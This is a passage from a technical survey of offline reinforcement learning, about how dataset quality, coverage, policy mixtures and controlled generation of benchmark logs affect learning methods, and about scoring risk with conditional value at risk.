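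TQ averages over episodes, so a short episode counts as much as a long one. The "mixed" CartPole logs take 20% of their steps from an expert, but an expert episode lasts up to 500 steps and a random one about 22. The first of these logs therefore contains roughly 40 expert episodes and 3,600 random ones. Its average return is 27.5 and its TQ about 0.01, although a fifth of its steps come from the expert.

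### What the coverage count leaves out

SACo is a simplified version of a theoretical measure, the entropy of the transitions that a policy generates. Entropy is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. Schweighofer and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$H(s,a,r,s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, H(r,s' \mid s,a) + H(\rho)$$

Here ρ(s, a) is the share of steps that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The first part measures randomness in the environment, and the second measures how evenly the policy spreads its visits. In a deterministic environment the first part is zero. The second is at most the logarithm of the number of different pairs visited, so Schweighofer and colleagues used that number as a simple stand-in.

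SACo counts each distinct state-action pair once, however often it appears in the log, so in a random environment it does not measure whether the log has enough repetitions to show a rare bad outcome. Suppose, as before, that one patient in ten reacts badly to two units. If the log has 20 records of that dose for some state, there is a 12% chance that none of them shows the reaction (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With 200 records the chance is practically zero, but SACo counts one pair in both cases.

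### How methods depend on quality and coverage

Schweighofer and colleagues then tested how much the two properties matter in six small environments with discrete actions: CartPole, MountainCar, two grid games and simplified versions of Breakout and Space Invaders. For each environment they generated five kinds of dataset: random, expert, mixed, noisy (from an expert that acts at random 20% of the time) and replay. They generated each kind five times, for a total of 150 datasets, and trained nine methods on every dataset with five seeds each, which produced 6,750 policies.

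The results for Breakout show the pattern well. The first two columns of numbers are averages over the five logs of each kind, calculated from the published returns and counts. The other columns show scores relative to the best online policy, which scores 1.

| Breakout log | TQ | SACo | Behavioural cloning | DQN | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
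| Mixed | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Noisy | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Replay | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Expert | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Behavioural cloning did better on higher-quality data. DQN, which has no safeguard against unfamiliar actions, learned almost nothing from the expert logs and did best on the replay logs, where coverage was widest. The related methods QR-DQN and REM performed similarly. BCQ and CQL, which keep the policy close to the logged data, did well when either quality or coverage was high, or when both were moderate.

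Coverage sometimes made up for a complete lack of quality. On random logs from Space Invaders, which had a TQ of zero, DQN scored 1.18 and CQL 1.24, both better than the online agent, while behavioural cloning scored 0.05.

Changing the kind of log changes quality and coverage together, so the experiment shows an association with each measure but does not isolate the effect of either. The scores are also optimistic, because Schweighofer and colleagues tested each policy in the environment throughout training and kept the best result.

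A similar trade-off appears within a single method on D4RL data. In *Expert or not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) trained TD3+BC with 12 settings of the weight that balances reinforcement learning against copying. More weight on reinforcement learning improved results on low-quality logs, but had no effect or made results worse on high-quality logs. A researcher who knew the quality of a log could therefore narrow the range of settings to try.

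### Counting in continuous spaces

Counting different state-action pairs works for a grid but not for most robots, where two recorded states are almost never identical. If every step is unique, the count gives the same coverage for all logs of the same size. CartPole, whose state is four continuous numbers, is already close to this limit, with 95,384 different pairs in the 100,000 steps of its first replay log.

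Researchers usually measure the diversity of continuous data by dividing each dimension into bins and counting the occupied cells, but the count depends on the bin size. Suppose one log contains ten different doses between 0.01 and 0.10, and another contains five doses spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. Counting distinct doses gives 10 for the first log and 5 for the second. With five bins of width 0.2 between 0 and 1, the first log occupies one bin and the second occupies all five.

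The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. HalfCheetah's state has 17 dimensions and its action has 6, so even two bins per dimension give 2²³ cells, about 8.4 million, more than the number of steps in any D4RL dataset for that robot.

Other measures don't use bins. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) scores sets of robot demonstrations by their signature entropy. On simulated manipulation tasks, robots that learned by imitation succeeded more often when their training set had higher entropy, with correlations between 0.74 and 1.00. The demonstrations came from people or controllers performing the task, so these results don't show that variety from bad episodes would help an imitator, and the Breakout results above suggest that it would not.

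### Coverage in the wrong places

SACo gives every state-action pair the same weight, whether or not a good policy would use it. A log that covers all of a building except the corridor to the exit could therefore score high, even though it lacks the pairs a policy needs to get out.

Theoretical work on offline RL uses a measure that takes this into account, the concentrability coefficient, which Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) define in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*. For a single target policy π it is the largest value of

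$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

over all pairs, where the top is how often π visits the pair and the bottom is how often the pair occurs in the log. A low value means that the log contains plenty of what the target policy does.

In the three-by-three grid, the expert spends a quarter of its steps on each of its four pairs. The expert log has the same proportions, so its coefficient is 1, the best possible. If the random log contains each of these pairs twice in 60 steps, its coefficient is (1/4) / (2/60) = 7.5. If the random log lacks one of them, its coefficient is infinite, even if it has 24 different pairs. By this measure, the expert log, with a SACo of 0.2, is better for learning the expert's route than the random log, with a SACo of 1.2. Nobody can compute the coefficient from a log alone, because it requires knowing how a good policy behaves.

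Coverage can also be high for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. One of the two grid games has obstacles that move at random, so the state keeps changing whatever the agent does. The expert logs for this game have an average SACo of 0.73, but DQN trained on them scored 0.12. On the random logs, with a SACo of 0.90, it scored 1.00. The expert logs contained many states but few alternative actions in each, and SACo counts state-action pairs without distinguishing variety in states from variety in actions.

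### Equal numbers, different mixtures

Two logs can also match on both measures and still suit different methods. If every episode in one log returns 50, and half the episodes in another return 0 and the other half return 100, both logs average 50. A method that favours the better episodes might reach 100 with the second log, but all episodes in the first log are equally good.

Wang and colleagues studied this problem with logs closer to what they expect from real collection. Safety and cost often force operators to follow nearly fixed rules, and large collections combine operators of different skill. Wang and colleagues therefore trained policies with soft actor-critic, removed all randomness from their actions, and combined the recordings in three ways:

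- The two-policy logs are half expert and half from a policy at 30% to 50% of expert level.
- The four-policy logs combine an expert with policies at 60%, 30% and 10% of its level.
- The ten-policy logs come from ten evenly spaced snapshots of one policy's training, up to 90% of expert level.

Wang and colleagues found that the average return, the spread of returns and SACo overlapped heavily between logs with different numbers of policies and amounts of randomness, so nobody could reliably tell from these numbers alone how a particular log was made. The methods' scores, however, differed greatly between mixtures. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five seeds. OptiDICE estimates how often a good policy would visit each recorded state-action pair and imitates the log accordingly.

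| Task | Method | Two policies | Four policies | Ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | IQL | 100.7 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| Hopper | OptiDICE | 45.2 | 77.9 | 89.9 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 85.6 | 50.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d | CQL | 4.3 | 9.9 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3+BC | 19.2 | 20.9 | 72.9 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | IQL | 92.0 | 95.7 | 45.2 |

If each policy supplies an equal share of the episodes, the four-policy and ten-policy logs both have an average quality of about half the expert's. Yet in Walker2d, CQL scored 9.9 on one and 83.4 on the other. The effect was reversed for IQL on the robot-arm task, where its score was half as high with the number of policies that had been better for CQL. On Hopper, the mixture that was best for IQL was worst for OptiDICE. Using more policies is therefore neither better nor worse in general.

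These results show that averages hide differences that affect the learner's performance. They do not quite prove that two logs with identical measurements can give very different scores, because Wang and colleagues compared groups of logs rather than matched individual logs. Wang and colleagues blame methods that apply the same degree of caution to every log. During training, their alternative adjusts the penalty for departing from the data. It raised OptiDICE's score on the four-policy HalfCheetah log from 15.9 to 47.0, though no single form of the penalty worked best in every case.

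### When coverage matters more than quality

In most studies, offline learning works worst on random data and best on data from a slightly noisy expert. van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, found the reverse in factory scheduling. In their main problem, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, each operation can run on any of several machines, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible.

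They built four training sets from 500 generated problems per problem size. The first came from 16 combinations of simple dispatching rules, such as "take the job with the most work left". The second came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules by recombining them. The third combined the first two, and the fourth came from choosing randomly among the allowed moves. They trained their method, which combines CQL's penalty with a model of the whole range of returns, on these sets. The gap in the table is the percentage by which the learned policy's schedules are longer than the best known ones.

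| Training data | Schedules per problem | SACo | TQ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Both | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

The policy trained on random schedules did best, although even the best of those schedules had an average gap of 28.2%. Across these four datasets and four more that mixed random moves into the rules, wider coverage was associated with smaller gaps (rank correlation −0.95). Quality had no significant relation to the gap.

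Stitching makes this possible. With 50 decisions and ten options at each, a random scheduler would produce one particular perfect schedule once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. But it makes the right choice at each decision one time in ten, so each right choice probably appears somewhere in a large log, and a method that learns values can combine them.

van Remmerden and colleagues argue that scheduling has two features that make this work. The reward at each step is exactly the delay that the step adds, so even a bad schedule gives accurate information about every choice in it. And every schedule has the same number of steps, so a random scheduler reaches the late decisions as often as an expert. A random walking robot, by contrast, falls over at once and never records what happens later.

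They tested the explanation by removing these features. When episodes had a 10% chance of ending early at each step, the gap after training on random data rose to 39.1%, compared with 27.4% for the dispatching rules. Random data also no longer did best when the reward came only at the end, with a gap of 13.7% against 12.9% for the genetic algorithm.

The evidence for coverage is weaker than the correlation suggests. Schweighofer and colleagues compare logs of equal size, but here the random set has over six times as many schedules as the set from dispatching rules, so part of its wider coverage comes from its size. Size alone does not ensure wide coverage, since the genetic algorithm produced twice as many schedules as the random scheduler but covered less than half as many pairs. The gaps also differ by less than three percentage points, and when training used only the smallest problems,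 all four sets gave gaps between 11.6% and 11.9%.

The advantage of random data also depends on the method. Behavioural cloning did best on the genetic algorithm's schedules, which had the highest quality. IQL, which never evaluates an action outside the dataset, did worst on the random schedules.

### What the measures show about D4RL and RL Unplugged

Schweighofer and colleagues applied their measures to the original D4RL logs for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They divided each dimension into bins, used the replay log as the reference, and relied on scores that CQL's inventors had published. Behavioural cloning again improved with data quality. Soft actor-critic without a safeguard did better than random only on logs with high coverage, and CQL could benefit from either quality or coverage.

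On the robot tasks, unlike the small games, no method came near the online agent without a large amount of expert data, however wide the dataset's coverage. Schweighofer and colleagues suspect that only a tiny fraction of the movements a jointed robot can make are useful, so most of a varied dataset is irrelevant. If so, a high SACo means much less for HalfCheetah than for Breakout.

Asadulaev and colleagues looked for a better measure of dataset quality on the same three robots. They point out that average reward can mislead because one very rewarding state can inflate it. To compute their alternative, the Bellman–Wasserstein distance, they first learn a value function for the behaviour policy from the log. They then draw random actions in the recorded states and compare them with the recorded actions, using both the estimated value of the random actions and their distance from the recorded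 ones.

This distance predicted the combined score of several offline methods better than the average reward or the average learned value did, and it took only about 10,000 training updates to compute. It is useful for judging whether a log is worth using, but it does not measure coverage. Because it was tested against a combined score, it also does not show which method to choose for a given log.

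None of these studies measured the diversity of RL Unplugged's datasets. Its Atari and control logs come from whole training histories, so they probably resemble the replay logs of Schweighofer and colleagues, which combined wide coverage with moderate quality and worked well for almost every method. That would fit the strong results on RL Unplugged of methods without safeguards.

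## Generating datasets with controlled properties

Measures such as coverage describe existing logs. In controlled data generation, a researcher uses a simulator to generate several logs that differ in one chosen property, then trains the same methods on each. Many newer benchmarks use this idea to some degree, but few change only one property at a time.

### The argument for controlled data

Controlling a dataset's properties matters because results depend on the dataset as well as the algorithm. Soft actor-critic came last on D4RL's running-robot tasks but near the top on RL Unplugged's control tasks. Omi and colleagues compared five sources of data and found that Kendall's τ for the optimality gap ranged from −0.16 to 0.60 across the ten pairs, so some pairs agreed no better than chance.

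Standard datasets differ from one another in several properties at once. For example, D4RL's medium and medium-expert datasets differ in average return, number of behaviour policies and size.

When two datasets differ in several ways at once, researchers cannot trace a change in score to one cause. CQL scored 18 points higher on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset than on its medium dataset, and the expert's episodes, the wider variety of behaviour or the extra million steps could each explain the gain. Testing more methods on the same two datasets would not help, because the datasets would still differ in all three ways.

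Two extra logs would separate the causes.

| Log | Steps | Behaviour policies | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 million | One | Medium |
| Middling | 1 million | One, better trained | Halfway between medium and expert |
| Half-size mixture | 1 million | Medium and expert | Halfway between medium and expert |
| Medium-expert | 2 million | Medium and expert | Halfway between medium and expert |

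Each log differs from the one above it in only one listed property: first quality, then mixture, then size. If CQL's score jumped between the middling log and the half-size mixture, the mixture would be the cause.

The main weakness of controlled generation is that changing one property of a dataset often changes another. A better policy usually repeats the same behavior more, so raising quality tends to narrow coverage. The researcher therefore has to measure every log after generating it and sometimes accept an approximate match to the intended properties.

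### A small factorial experiment

Changing one property at a time can also mislead when properties affect each other. Suppose a method gets these invented scores on four logs of equal size.

| | Narrow coverage | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 20 | 65 |
| High quality | 70 | 75 |

Raising only the quality of the low-quality, narrow log adds 50 points, and widening only its coverage adds 45. Adding the two gains predicts a score of 115 for a log with both, but the true score is 75, because higher quality adds 50 points when coverage is narrow and only 10 when it is wide. Statisticians call this an interaction, and detecting it requires a factorial design, which tests all four combinations. The example is realistic, since CQL did well in the simplified Breakout game when either quality or coverage was high.

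Adding size as a third property, with 100,000 or 1 million steps, doubles the number of logs to eight. The training runs then multiply.

| Choice | Number | Training runs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of quality, coverage and size | 8 | 8 |
| Independently generated copies of each log | 3 | 24 |
| Methods | 4 | 96 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 480 |
| Simulated robots | 3 | 1,440 |

The copies matter because one recipe can produce very different logs, as happened with the five "expert" logs for CartPole. With a single copy, a researcher could mistake chance variation for the effect of a property.

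Tuning requires more runs. Trying 20 settings with one seed each, then repeating the best with five seeds, takes 25 runs for each of the 288 combinations of log, method and robot, or 7,200 in all. At four minutes per run, the time Jackson and colleagues reported for IQL, this would take 20 days on one GPU.

### Exploring first and adding rewards later

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, introduced the recipe behind the ExORL logs. It has three stages.

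1. Collect: an agent acts in a simulator for 1 million steps without any reward. Yarats and colleagues used nine collectors. One acted at random, three sought situations that their own models predicted badly, two tried to spread their visits over the state space, and three learned a repertoire of distinct skills.
2. Relabel: the researcher picks a task and computes the reward that each recorded step would have earned in it.
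3. Learn: an offline method trains on the relabelled log.

Relabelling rewards gives unusually tight control over a dataset, because it changes the task while keeping the states, actions and size exactly the same. For example, a step in which a robot runs forward earns a reward if the task is to run forward but none if the task is to run backward. The learners trained on a single log of a two-legged walker nearly solved standing and walking, but fell further short of the best possible result on running.

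The best method depended on how the logs were collected. Yarats and colleagues trained behavioural cloning, CQL, critic-regularised regression, TD3+BC and plain TD3, an online method with no safeguard for offline learning. On exploratory logs, plain TD3 usually beat the three methods designed for offline learning, probably because the logs had wide coverage and the safeguards were little needed, as in D4RL's smallest maze. On logs from an agent that had been pursuing a task, TD3+BC was strongest.

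They also compared an exploratory log with the training history of an agent that had learned to make the walker stand. Across four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping), plain TD3 scored 106% higher on average with the exploratory log. The training history was good for standing but did not transfer to the other tasks.

Yarats and colleagues came closer to a controlled design by mixing exploratory and task-directed episodes in different proportions while holding the total at 1 million steps. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. On the original task, including a small share of exploratory data let TD3 match TD3+BC trained on task data alone. TD3+BC and behavior cloning made poor use of the mixtures. Dataset size cannot explain these results, but quality and coverage still change together as the proportion changes.

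More exploration does not always produce better data. With a simulated Jaco arm, random actions produced a better dataset than any of the eight exploring agents, because those agents drove the arm into positions outside its workspace. The best collection method also depended on the size of the dataset. A skill-learning agent did best at 100,000 steps, while one that sought prediction errors did best at millions of steps.

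Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, asked similar questions about the model-based method DreamerV3. They compared three agents on 31 tasks. The active agent collected its own data as it learned. The passive agent trained on the active agent's complete log. The tandem agent trained on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random starting weights.

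The tandem agent still did worse on many tasks. Its policy drifted towards states that the active agent had rarely visited, and it could not collect data there to correct its model. The data one agent collects for itself is therefore less useful to another agent, even one with the same design.

Chen and colleagues then trained the passive agent on only the second half of the active agent's log, which they treated as expert data, and it performed worse than when trained on the whole log. The second half has better episodes but also fewer steps, so the effects of data quality and dataset size are mixed in this comparison. Pure exploration data generally helped the offline agents, but it was less useful than task-directed data on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run using camera images. On those tasks, it worked better to reward the collector for both the task and exploration.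 Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone recording expert demonstrations for robots record exploration too. Letting the passive agent collect about 10% of its data itself restored most of the lost performance, though the training is then no longer strictly offline.

### Scripts, play and demonstrations

Agents that explore behave differently from the people and control programs that produce most real logs. *D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that uses models of real robots and more realistic sources of data.

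Its walking tasks use the same dataset but test the robot under different conditions. The dataset contains the full training history of an A1, a four-legged robot, as it learned to track speeds of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second. One task requires a speed of 0.75 metres per second, which is within the recorded range, and another requires 1.25, which is outside it. In a third, the robot must walk over bumps and slopes, although the data was recorded only on flat ground.

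D5RL's kitchen tasks use about 20 hours of new recordings, made by people controlling a robot arm through virtual reality. An experienced operator recorded 500 demonstrations of one task. Several operators of varying skill recorded 1,000 episodes of "play", moving two to six objects in no fixed order. The objects' positions, the lighting and the camera angles change from episode to episode. D5RL also includes an older set of kitchen recordings that D4RL used, now with camera images. In D5RL, the "mixed" tasks have recordings of the full set of objects and the "partial" tasks do not, the reverse of D4RL's usage.

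For the sorting tasks, a script controls an arm that should put a shoe and a toy into separate bins. The script often picks the wrong bin, so the 2,000 episodes contain both halves of the task but few complete successes.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at 0.75 m/s | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Run at 1.25 m/s | 0.68 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| Older kitchen recordings, mixed | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
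| Randomised kitchen, demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Randomised kitchen, play data, mixed | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sorting, scripted data | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

In the top two rows, cloning learns the same behaviour for both speeds because it ignores rewards, and that behaviour suits only the slower speed. IQL could use the relabelled rewards to favour the faster steps in the log. Elsewhere, cloning often matched or beat reinforcement learning. A variant of IQL that generates actions by gradually removing random noise did slightly better on sorting, with 0.17.

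The difference between demonstrations and play in the randomised kitchen is harder to interpret because the operators' skill, their purpose and the number of episodes all change together. D5RL tests methods on a wider range of sources, but it does not show which feature of a source makes it hard to learn from.

### One difficulty at a time

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark used to compare many recent methods, comes closer to this ideal. Controllable datasets are one of its design principles. It uses simulated data instead of fixed human recordings so that researchers can reproduce and adjust the data, and it includes the scripts that generate them. It has 85 datasets in eight types of environment. The learner has to reach any requested state and is tested on five goals per task.

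The ant-maze logs, for example, all come from the same kind of walking policy, which steers towards waypoints, but each log or maze adds a different difficulty.

- The "navigate" log holds long walks between random goals, with some noise in the actions.
- The "stitch" log holds only short trips of at most four cells, so the learner may have to join up to eight of them.
- The "explore" log sends the robot in a new random direction every 10 steps, with a great deal of noise.
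- The giant maze is twice the size of the large one and tests planning over long distances.
- The teleport maze has the size of the large one and adds black holes. A robot that enters one comes out of a randomly chosen white hole, and one of the three white holes is a dead end.

The preprint *OGBench* (2024) gives the success rates in percent. Contrastive RL learns the value of the logged behaviour and improves on that behaviour once. Quasimetric RL learns a kind of distance between states. HIQL, which is based on IQL, uses one policy to pick intermediate goals and another to reach them.

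| Maze and log | Cloning | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, navigate | 24 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Large, stitch | 3 | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| Large, explore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Giant, navigate | 0 | 16 | 14 | 65 |
| Teleport, navigate | 26 | 53 | 35 | 42 |

Contrastive RL is only 8 points behind HIQL on the standard log, but 56 points behind on the log of short trips. The larger gap fits contrastive RL's design, because the method learns what followed each step in the log, and no short trip covers the full route. A benchmark with only the top row would not have shown this gap.

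In the teleport maze, HIQL loses its lead to contrastive RL. Park and colleagues explain that HIQL and quasimetric RL estimate the values of states but not of actions, so they treat lucky teleports as repeatable. But the related method GCIVL, which also estimates only state values, scored 16% in the large maze and 39% in the teleport maze. Teleporters also open new routes, so the two mazes differ in more than randomness.

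The preprint's cleanest one-factor experiment varies the strength of the random noise added to the actions of an expert, a script that moves a cube with a robot arm. Removing the noise cut the success rate from 99% to 6%. A noiseless expert produces the kind of narrow dataset that D4RL warns about, with no mistakes to learn from. The preprint concludes that people who collect data may need to prioritize coverage over good performance.

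On D4RL's large ant maze, which has one test goal, a goal-reaching version of IQL scored 64% and quasimetric RL scored 37%. On OGBench's large maze, which has five goals, the same version of IQL scored 34% and quasimetric RL scored 75%. The preprint attributes the reversal to the number of goals, but the two benchmarks also use different datasets. Testing both methods on a single goal with OGBench's dataset would separate the effect of the number of goals from the effect of the data.

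Relabelling also makes OGBench's data usable for ordinary offline RL, as in ExORL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* uses versions that label each recorded step with a reward for one fixed goal. The 50 standard tasks come from ten environments with five goals each.

### Cautious operators and small logs

The methods described so far tend to add variety to a dataset, but data from a factory is more likely to have too little. In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) argued that operators of real systems act conservatively, record limited data and must check a policy before using it. Their benchmark covers robot locomotion, industrial control, stock trading and energy storage in buildings.

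NeoRL trains soft actor-critic in each environment and saves policies at about 25%, 50% and 75% of its best return. At each level it selects four policies with similar returns. Three generate the training log, and the fourth generates a separate test log, a tenth as large, for choosing among trained policies. The training logs contain 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories. This gives a factorial design of quality and size with nine training logs per environment, except for stock trading, which lacks the largest size and has six. The design does not control coverage, because better policies visit different states.

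Qin and colleagues also changed the baseline from the log's average return to the return of the noiseless policy. In most of the environments, they added noise to 20% of the recorded actions, which lowers the log's average return. Suppose the policy running in a factory earns 50 and its noisy log averages 40. A learned policy that earns 45 beats the log, but the factory would do better to keep the old policy. Many methods did not clearly beat the noiseless policy, and cloning beat the offline RL methods on nearly half of the tasks. Choosing policies with offline estimates was hardly better than choosing at random.

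Most later users of the benchmark do not vary dataset size. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), following earlier papers, tests three robots at three quality levels but only with 1,000 trajectories. The low-quality logs remain difficult. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists scores from 6.2 to 30.7 for 13 methods on the low-quality Hopper log. Only three methods score above 25, which is roughly the level of the policies that produced the data.

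A successor, NeoRL-2, adds delays and outside disturbances to tasks from industry, nuclear fusion and healthcare. According to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), the strongest existing method across NeoRL-2's seven datasets was TD3+BC, from 2021. The paper's new method had the best score on four of them. These tasks are closer to real applications, but they differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which feature makes a task hard.

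Operators are also more cautious in some situations than in others. Doctors might all give a stable patient one unit of a drug but choose anything from one to four units for a patient who is getting worse. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) studies this uneven variation, which statisticians call heteroskedasticity. If a method applies the same strength of constraint to every state, a tight constraint keeps the sicker patient's dose near the doctors' average, while a loose one allows untried doses for the stable patient.

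A controlled test would need two logs with the same total amount of noise. In one, the collector acts at random 20% of the time everywhere. In the other, it acts at random 40% of the time in half of the steps and never in the rest. A difference in score would then come from how unevenly the noise is spread.

### Changing a log after collection

A cheaper approach is to collect one large log and derive the variants from it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for safe reinforcement learning, where each step carries a cost as well as a reward. The aim is

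$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

where R is a trajectory's total reward, C its total cost and κ the limit. In a driving task, for instance, the reward might measure progress and the cost might count collisions.

Liu and colleagues trained expert policies under different cost limits and gathered over 75,000 trajectories for 38 tasks in robot control and driving. They then altered the data with three filters. The density filter changes how many trajectories remain in each region of cost and reward. The discard filter removes all trajectories within a chosen range. The outlier filter falsely labels selected dangerous trajectories as safe and highly rewarding. Varying the cost limit does not control how a collecting policy treats chance, which requires a separate method.

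Here is an invented log with a cost limit of 10.

| Trajectory | Cost | Reward | Density filter | Discard filter | Outlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | keep | keep | unchanged |
| B | 8 | 60 | keep | remove | unchanged |
| C | 9 | 62 | remove | remove | unchanged |
| D | 30 | 90 | keep | keep | unchanged |
| E | 35 | 95 | keep | keep | cost 3, reward 110 |

The density filter drops C because it is nearly the same as B. The discard filter leaves one overly cautious trajectory and two overly risky ones, so the learner has no example that is both safe and good. After the outlier filter, the most dangerous trajectory looks like the best one.

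Most methods incurred lower costs with more trajectories. A version of Decision Transformer performed well with sparse data, while two methods based on Q-learning were sensitive to the amount of data. Outliers badly hurt the performance of one of these two, CPQ, which earned less reward and incurred more cost on one group of robot tasks.

Selecting data also had a large effect on cloning. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, cloning every trajectory gave an average cost of 2.30 times the limit and a reward of 0.34. Cloning only the safe ones reduced the cost to 0.60 times the limit and the reward to 0.27.

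The filters are deterministic, so two laboratories that use the same settings get the same log, and neither has to collect new data. But the filters can only remove or falsify what the experts recorded, so they cannot add a situation that no expert reached. Because removing trajectories shrinks the log, a researcher who discards the safe successes should also train on a log with the same number of trajectories removed at random, to show how much of the effect comes from the smaller size.

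### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to synthetic datasets is that they may not resemble real logs. No hospital would let an agent explore at random, and a script that sorts shoes into the wrong bin may not make the same mistakes as a tired worker. The low agreement between data sources gives this objection some support, since methods can rank differently even on two kinds of machine-generated data. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated robots lack the randomness of fields such as trading.

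Park and colleagues reply that tests on real problems matter, but research on algorithms needs analysis tools at least as much. They note that influential methods, including DQN and CQL, began in simulators, and that findings about language models from synthetic text have carried over to real text. These examples show that such findings can transfer, but not how often, because they are all successes. A more modest defence of controlled experiments is that they identify which property to look for. Someone who learns that a method fails without action noise can check whether a real log contains enough variation before relying on the method.

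Another objection is the compute required. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 GPU hours for 2,000 experiments, about 10 hours each. At that rate, the 1,440 runs in the factorial example would take 14,400 GPU hours before any tuning. Faster code helps, as do filters, which eliminate the compute for data collection but not for training.

Researchers can also run only part of a factorial design. With four well-chosen logs out of the eight, each level of each property appears twice and the number of runs falls to 720. However, the effect of size then cannot be separated from the interaction between quality and coverage. That interaction is probably large for methods such as CQL, so it may be better to test fewer methods on all eight logs.

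The remaining objection is that designers choose the properties, and may choose ones that suit their own method. A researcher whose algorithm joins fragments well has an incentive to vary fragment length. OGBench shares three of its four authors with HIQL, the method that did best on most of the benchmark's maze tasks. OGBench also adjusted task difficulty to bring out contrasts between methods, and aimed to include, for each task type, at least one task that the best method solved 20% to 30% of the time.

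The results do not suggest that the benchmark was designed to favour HIQL, however. It solved 12% of the smallest button puzzles, against 95% for the goal-reaching version of IQL, and 15% of the single-cube tasks, against 68%. Biased choices are also possible with ordinary benchmarks, where Omi and colleagues found favourable subsets. Public generation scripts make such choices easier to detect, because other researchers can add a missing property and rerun the test. Researchers could also name the properties and levels before training, then report every combination, including those where their own method loses.

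## Testing whether a learned policy avoids bad outcomes

Researchers can also add randomness to a dataset, but this does little to test for risk if the score is still an average return. For the intensive-care patient, two units of the drug would still score higher than one, despite the one-in-ten chance of a bad reaction. A test for risk needs tasks in which chance can produce bad outcomes, and a score that depends on them.

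### Scoring the worst outcomes

Most work on risk in offline RL uses conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. At a level of 0.1, the researcher sorts the episodes by return and averages the worst tenth. At a level of 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

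where Z is the return and F⁻¹(τ) is its quantile function, the value that a share τ of the returns fall below.

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes a single decision between a risky choice and a safe one. The risky choice gives a reward of 9, but with probability 0.05 it also gives a penalty of 40, for a total of −31. The safe choice gives a reward of 5. Both rewards also include a little noise, omitted from the calculation here.

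The risky choice has a mean of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−31) = 7, so it is better on average. Losses make up half of the worst tenth of its outcomes, and payoffs of 9 make up the other half, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is (−31 + 9) / 2 = −11, far below the safe choice's 5. For any α of at least 0.05, the risky choice's CVaR is 9 − 2/α.

| Level α | Risky choice | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −31 | 5 |
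| 0.1 | −11 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 (the mean) | 7 | 5 |

The two choices are equally good at a level of 0.5, so gambling is better for someone who cares about the worst 60% of outcomes but not for someone who cares about the worst 40%. The data don't determine which level is right. Most of the papers discussed below use 0.1.

Fukazawa and colleagues trained several methods on 10,000 logged examples of this problem, 80% of them risky. Methods that maximise the average favoured the risky choice. Their method for maximising CVaR made many risky choices early in training, then moved to the safe ones as it learned how large the rare losses were.

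### Why the standard tasks cannot show risk aversion

Every episode has the same return if the simulator is deterministic, every episode starts in the same state, and the policy always takes the same action in a given state. The worst tenth of episodes is then as good as the average. In practice, D4RL's robots start in slightly different positions and some policies choose partly at random, so returns vary. CVaR can then expose an unreliable policy, such as one that falls over from some starting positions. It cannot show whether the policy would turn down a gamble, because the task doesn't include one. Without the 5% chance of a loss in the example above, the choice with a reward of 9 would be better at every α.

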